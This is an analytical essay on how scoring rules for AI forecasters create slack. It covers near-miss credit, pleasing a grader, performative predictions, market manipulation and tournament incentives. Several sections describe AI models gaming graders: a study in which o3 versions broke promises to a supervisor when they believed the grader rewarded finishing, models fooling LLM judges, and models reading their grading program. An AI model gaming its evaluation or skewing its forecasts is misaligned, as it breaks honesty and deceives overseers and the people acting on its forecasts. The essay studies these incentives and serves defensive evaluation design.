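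Scoring the probability given to each period separates an overdue prediction from one that was always about a later date. A model that gives an event a 5% chance before 2030 and a 60% chance in the five years after that loses almost no points if the event hasn't happened by 2030. A model that put nearly all its probability on 2029 can still forecast in 2030 that the event will happen later, but the scorer should treat this as a new forecast and score it from 2030 onwards.

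However, the score can't yet test a model's predictions for later years. In the five-year example, a model could assign 6% to the first year and 84% in total to the next four. After one year, its score would be the same as the honest forecaster's. The exaggeration would start to affect its score in the second year, to which the model assigned 21% instead of 6%.

### Comparing early rankings with final ones

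Even a proper early score can rank forecasters differently from the final score. In a simulation by Taggart and colleagues, one forecaster had good information but predicted failures too late, while another had less information but used it correctly. When the CRPS was stopped at six months, the first forecaster scored better (0.380 against 0.440, where lower is better). At 12 months, the second scored better (0.920 against 0.943). Both rankings are right, because the first forecaster was more useful to someone deciding what to do within six months. But anyone who used the early ranking to judge long-range skill would have chosen the worse forecaster.

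Scores can still be useful when a large share of outcomes are "not yet". Taggart and colleagues also compared two Australian systems that forecast when rivers will flood. In more than 81% of the 665 forecast rounds, the water didn't reach the lowest flood level within the seven-day limit. For that level, the systems' average errors under the stopped CRPS were 3.29 and 3.74 hours, which was still a statistically significant difference.

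These tests used products and rivers, so they can't show how much early scoring distorts the rankings of language models. Researchers could measure this by asking many models to forecast the week in which each of several hundred unrelated events will happen, if at all, within a six-month limit. After one, two and four months, they would rank the models by the questions that had already resolved, by the questions whose closing dates had passed, and by a censored score on all the questions. At the end, they would check which of the three methods had come closest to the final ranking. The questions would need a range of closing dates, or the second method would have nothing to score until the end.

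If the ranking by resolved questions did about as well as the others, the bias would be a minor problem for short benchmarks. If it repeatedly favoured models that expect things to happen too soon, benchmark designers would have good reason to drop it and ask for dates. Either way, some doubt would remain about ten-year forecasts, because a model that judges the next six months well may still be wrong about when slower changes will come.

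## How an evaluated AI can exploit the slack

A loose scoring rule leaves slack, meaning room for a forecaster to improve its score without forecasting better. An AI may read the rule and work out what scores well, or training may push it towards whatever scores well without any reasoning about the rule. The evidence that AIs do this is much stronger for some kinds of slack than for others.

### Claiming near misses

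Suppose a scorer lets forecasters argue that a failed prediction nearly came true, and recodes the outcome from 0 to c if the argument works. A model that believes an event has probability q, and expects the argument to work every time, now expects a Brier score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)(c − p)²

The report that minimises this is

p = q + (1 − q)c

If a model's actual estimate is 30% and c = 0.3, its best report is 51%. That report has an expected score of 0.103, compared with 0.147 for an honest 30% (lower is better). Readers would then see a forecast that the event will probably happen, even though the model's actual estimate is 30%.

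One possible remedy is to apply the same credit in the other direction, so that every success counts as 1 − c instead of 1. The best report is then q + (1 − 2q)c:

| What the model believes | Best report if only failures are recoded | Best report if successes are recoded too |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 32% |
| 30% | 51% | 42% |
| 50% | 65% | 50% |
| 80% | 86% | 62% |

This reduces the inflation at 30%, but it also pulls confident forecasts towards 50%. Symmetric credit works much better if the scorer keeps it for outcomes that really were close. Let a be the chance of a narrow failure and b the chance of a narrow success. The best report is then

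p = q + c(a − b)

Suppose a law has a 30% chance of passing by 30 June, including a 10% chance of passing in June itself, and another 10% chance of passing in July. If the scorer gives partial credit for passage in July but deducts none for passage in June, the report with the best expected score is 33%. If the scorer treats both months as close, the best report is 30%, which is the honest answer. Treating both sides as close doesn't always make the honest answer best, because the chances of narrowly failing and narrowly happening may not be equal. An unlikely event may have an 8% chance of narrowly failing and a 3% chance of narrowly happening, and a model that believes the event has a 5% chance would then get its best expected score by reporting 6.5%.

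The incentive is worse if the scorer accepts such claims only from forecasters who predicted the event. Suppose only forecasts above 50% can claim the credit of 0.3. A model that believes the event has a 10% chance then expects a score of 0.09 if it reports 10% and about 0.06 if it reports just over 50%. Because lower scores are better, the model does better by predicting an event it considers very unlikely.

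So far, this argument rests on incentives, and nobody has observed the effect. Tetlock's experts claimed near misses, but nobody had promised them credit for near misses when they made their forecasts, so we can't tell from their record whether such a promise inflates forecasts. The closest evidence from AI is the 2025 experiment by Turtel and colleagues, in which a flaw in the training algorithm led the model to exaggerate. A model trained with near-miss credit would probably learn to inflate its forecasts in the same way.

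If every failure earned the same credit c, readers could undo the inflation by computing (0.51 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3) = 0.30. They can't when a judge decides each case, because the credit depends on how well the model argues.

Criteria fixed in advance remove this kind of slack, but they sometimes produce absurd rulings. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to confirm it, so the market resolved No. Gil notes that a trusted arbiter could have followed the spirit of the question, but forecasters would then have had to predict the arbiter's ruling as well as the launch. An easier safeguard is to look for flaws before the question opens. Polymarket has paid bounties of hundreds of dollars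 to people who found them.

### Pleasing the grader now

If a developer wants to reward a forecast about 2035 today, someone has to judge how good it looks, and the model does best by giving the forecast the judge will rate highest. Suppose the judge thinks an event has an 80% chance, the model's own estimate is 40%, and the reward is −(p − 0.8)², where p is the probability the model reports. The model maximizes its reward by reporting 80%.

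The developer could promise to score the forecast again when the outcome arrives. If this later score counts w times as much as the first one, the best report is

(0.8 + 0.4w) / (1 + w)

This gives 60% if the two scores count equally and 44% if the later one counts nine times as much. But, as with recursive forecasting, the later score affects the model's answer only if the model expects it to happen. If it assigns only a one-in-nine chance to being scored again in 2035, even the ninefold weight lowers the figure only to 60%. The developer will probably have replaced the model by then, so the correction may come too late to change its behaviour.

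Vague claims are a problem even when the outcome is known. Suppose a model can choose between predicting "serious disruption to the job market by 2035", which has a 90% chance of being judged true, and predicting that US unemployment will exceed 8%, which has a 20% chance. If it states honest probabilities, its expected Brier score is 0.09 on the vague claim and 0.16 on the precise one. Lower scores are better, so the model would look like a better forecaster if it made the less informative claim. Having someone else write the questions prevents this, but then the model can't point out developments the question writer hadn't thought of.

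There is good evidence, though not from forecasting, that training can make models follow their graders. A model that acts to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that acts as its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, an automated grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Any large difference in the copies' behaviour should then come from their beliefs about the grader and the leadership.

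The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
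|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 9% is the most revealing figure. It shows that this version could keep its word and usually did when it believed the grader would reward it.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and EU law. The models' preferences changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two.

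It is a reasonable inference that models would treat distant forecasts the same way, because a grader reading a forecast about 2035 has only the text, while a coding grader can at least run the program. The released models also had safety training, which may have reduced the tendency.

Researchers could test this without waiting for 2035. They could make one copy of a model believe that graders like bold long-range forecasts and another that graders like cautious ones, and ask both the same questions. If the two copies gave very different probabilities, that would show that their forecasts depend on what they believe graders like, whatever the right answers turn out to be.

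Persuasive wording can also raise the scores that language models give as graders. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 models tested as judges tended to score incorrect mathematical solutions higher when the wording was persuasive. Training can teach models to exploit such weaknesses. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), some models trained against language-model judges learned to get wrong answers accepted, though only on hard problems. Those judges had a reference answer, which a judge of long-range forecasts lacks.

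The obvious defence is to hide the model's argument for its forecast from the grader, as Turtel and colleagues did. But then the grader can't reward good reasoning behind an unlucky forecast. Nor can it assess a forecast about 2035 until the outcome is known, because without the argument it has only a number to judge.

### Changing the event or the measurement

Proofs that a scoring rule rewards honesty assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Public forecasts often do affect it, and a long wait before resolution gives a forecast more time to do so. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyzes scoring rules without this assumption. Let f(p) be the event's true probability once the model has reported p. A report is honest if f(p) = p, meaning the event is exactly as likely as the model said.

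Suppose that

f(p) = 0.3 + s(p − 0.3)

where s is the strength of the forecast's influence. With s = 0.2, raising the forecast by ten percentage points makes the event two points more likely. The only honest report is 30%, but it doesn't get the best expected Brier score:

| Influence | Report | True chance after the report | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% (honest) | 30% | 0.210 |
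| 0.2 | 23% (best score) | 29% | 0.207 |
| 0.5 | 30% (honest) | 30% | 0.210 |
| 0.5 | 0% (best score) | 15% | 0.150 |

Unlikely events are easier to predict. The model therefore gains by talking the event down, even though its report is then too low. As long as the best report lies strictly between 0% and 100%, the error in this example is

f(p) − p = s(½ − p)

The error grows as the model's influence increases and as its report moves away from 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some cases like this one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reports affect events, the best-scoring report is almost never honest unless it is at an extreme, such as 0% or 100%.

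The researchers' bank-run example shows why this could be dangerous. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. Under the researchers' made-up formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest, because each matches the chance of a run once readers have seen it. The Brier score gives the model no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, since the expected score is 0.09 for both. The model can do better by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the true chance to about 95% and improves the expected score to 0.054.

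For yes-or-no questions, a scorer can choose a proper rule that keeps the error as small as desired. But its penalties are extremely uneven. The same misreport might cost millions of dollars at one probability and a few cents at another, so a model trained on the rule might forecast badly wherever the penalties are small. For questions with three or more outcomes, the researchers prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. This is a problem for people who want to give credit for closeness, because their method requires probabilities over many values or dates.

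As another remedy, the developer can treat the event's probability after the last report as fixed and train the next report to match it, instead of rewarding the model for the combined effect of its report and the outcome. In the example with s = 0.2, a model that starts at 50% would move to 34%, then to 30.8%, then to 30.2%, and finally to the honest 30%. In the bank example, however, a model that started just below 60% would drift down to 10%, while one that started just above 60% would drift up to 90%. Both would end up honest, but the bank's safety would depend on where the training began.

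Training on past events avoids the problem, since no forecast can influence them. For future events, an evaluator can keep the forecasts secret until the questions resolve, but this is a serious loss if people wanted the forecasts in order to act on them. A warning that a dam is likely to fail, for example, should not be kept secret. If engineers read the warning and repair the dam, strict scoring penalizes the model even though the warning served its purpose. This is one of the better arguments for letting a judge look at what happened.

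A forecaster can also interfere with how an event is measured, without changing the event itself. Gil quotes an account of a Polymarket question about how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The count compared his total number of tweets at the start and end of the week, so deleting old tweets would lower it. Someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars during a live stream and offered more on certain conditions.

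Provisional credit is easier to manipulate, because a market price can move without any change in the event. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes an apparently fake 2017 poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The day after the poll was published, the price of a bet on Stabenow's re-election on PredictIt, a prediction market, fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents, then recovered to 70 cents. A forecast of 65% for Stabenow would have incurred a penalty of 0.017 against the earlier price but only 0.0004 against the lowest one. The poll's main purpose may not have been to move the market, but it shows how easily someone could do so. Scoring the forecast again after the election would correct the ranking, but a model trained on the false price would already have learned from it.

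People have tried to influence outcomes and have moved prices with false information, whether or not they meant to move them. For AI forecasters, the danger is still theoretical. In some of the coding evaluations that Højmark and colleagues describe, some versions of o3 searched for and read the program that graded them in up to a third of samples. An AI agent that could edit web pages or post online would have similar opportunities in forecasting, especially on questions that take ten years to resolve. Evaluators can make this harder by resolving questions from several independent sources, but this takes more work, and the sources sometimes disagree.

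### Choosing questions and taking long shots

Contests also create slack, because forecasters care about where they rank. Sempere and Lawsen studied the rules of Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, three platforms where people forecast public questions.

If a platform ranks forecasters by their average Brier score, a forecaster can improve their rank by skipping hard questions. An honest forecast for an event with probability q has an expected score of q(1 − q), so a forecaster whose average is 0.16 should skip every question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know the probability exactly. A forecast between 40% and 60% would worsen their average whatever happened. These are often the questions on which other people most need help.

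A prize for the top few places also rewards risk-taking. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one forecaster knew the true probability distribution for every question and competed against 30 others. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, and 17.3% of the time when misstating the uncertainty on two questions. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful group was skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. Honest forecasters of the same skill reached the top five less often than unskilled forecasters who got lucky.

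The worst incentive that they found came from questions that can end early. Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's daily scores over the time that a question had actually been open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves No after a year. If the event happens, two weeks of forecasts determine the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports p for those two weeks and 0% afterwards expects a score of

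0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p²

A forecaster who believes 10% maximizes their expected score by reporting 74%. Giving each day the same weight, fixed in advance, whether or not the question ends early, makes 10% the best report again. However, someone who correctly forecasts an early event then gets a disappointingly small score, which Metaculus has to explain to confused users.

There is some evidence that people respond to such incentives. A question on CSET-Foretell about whether the US government would sue certain large technology companies could resolve No only years later. A leading forecaster on the site wrote that by then "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions". On Good Judgment Open, the crowd's forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office started out suspiciously high. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone did this deliberately, since forecasters can pick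 up a bad habit just by noticing what scores well. A model in training could pick it up the same way.

Some of these rules have changed since 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explained that forecasters on Metaculus used to gain points on many questions even if they were as wrong as possible. This rewarded people for answering every question with little thought. In late 2023, Metaculus replaced the points with scores that compare each forecast either with chance or with other people's forecasts.

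Since March 2024, Metaculus tournaments have ranked people by the sum of their scores relative to other forecasters, with zero for any question they skip. So forecasters no longer gain by skipping a hard question on which they expect to beat the others. Many tournaments also hide the crowd's forecast at first so that nobody can copy it. Metaculus was already weighting early resolutions correctly in 2021.

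Metaculus now makes prize money proportional to the square of a forecaster's total score. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* applied the old and new rules to past tournaments and found that the winner's average share would fall from 41% to 21%. The new rule weakens the reward for long shots but doesn't remove it. Suppose honest forecasts would be certain to score 100 points in total, while a gamble would have an equal chance of scoring 40 or 150. The gamble's average score is lower, at 95, but its average square is 12,050, compared with 10,000 for honest forecasts. If the forecaster has 900 more points from other questions, honest forecasts have the higher average square, 1,000,000 compared with 993,050. The new rule is therefore nearly proper in long tournaments, as Metaculus says, but not in short ones. Metaculus also no longer pays prizes below $50, which gives someone on course for $40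 a reason to gamble.

CSET-Foretell later became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and the platform has since closed. According to the initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it still let people skip questions on which they felt unable to make an informed judgment, and it compared their Brier scores with the crowd's. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the early-resolution problem since the US government tournament that made its superforecasters known. It pointed out the flaw at the time, but the other participants voted against fixing it. The private platform on which superforecasters work was already using a proper scoring rule in 2021.

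The evidence on contests is indirect for AI, since the simulations didn't involve language models and the examples come from people. The incentive may also act mainly on developers, who decide how a bot forecasts and which results to publicise. A developer could enter 20 versions of a bot, each with a different bold guess, and advertise the one whose guess happened to be right.

Compulsory questions work better as a defence when the forecasters are AIs than when they are people. Someone who has to forecast 500 questions will answer many of them carelessly, or give up, but a model can answer them all for little more than the computing cost. An evaluator could also require each developer to name one main entry before the questions open. Sempere and Lawsen suggest replacing fixed prizes with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets, so that forecasters try to raise their expected score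 instead of their chance of coming first. If the number of tickets rises too slowly with the score, forecasters gain little from working hard, and if it rises too steeply, they have a reason to try long shots again.
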